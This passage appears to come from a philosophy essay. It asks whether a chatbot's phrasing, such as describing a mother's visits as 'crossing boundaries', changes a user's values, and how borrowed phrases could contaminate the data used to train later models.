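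This reply is right about many cases, and it puts the burden of proof on Monti. But it doesn't cover a woman who used to find the visits tiresome and rather touching. Once she thinks of them as crossing a boundary, she may feel that her mother is wronging her, and want an apology where she used to want an hour's notice. A researcher would have to ask her about more than the phrase, such as whether she would mind her mother coming round unannounced out of loneliness, and whether she would feel she owed her own daughter a telephone call. If her answers had changed along with her vocabulary, it would be hard to argue that only the wording was new.

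Even that would not make it capture, since therapists and advice columnists can spread a phrase too, and the woman might decide on reflection that she had been right to mind. It would be worrying if she could no longer describe the visits in any other way, or if everyone she talked to had got the phrase from the same chatbot. Newspaper columnists, by contrast, have rivals who strongly disagree with them, and some of those rivals will say so in print.

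The designative theorist has a different reason to worry about borrowed phrases. If the woman writes about boundaries online, developers may later collect her words as evidence of what people value and train the next model on them. Smart and colleagues also describe a trend towards using models in place of human raters. A model's preference for the phrase could then reach the next model without involving anyone like her. The designative theorist sees this as contaminated evidence, a problem developers could reduce by asking people directly, without a chatbot involved. For an expressive theorist, that might come too late, because by then the woman could sincerely say that boundaries are what she cares about.
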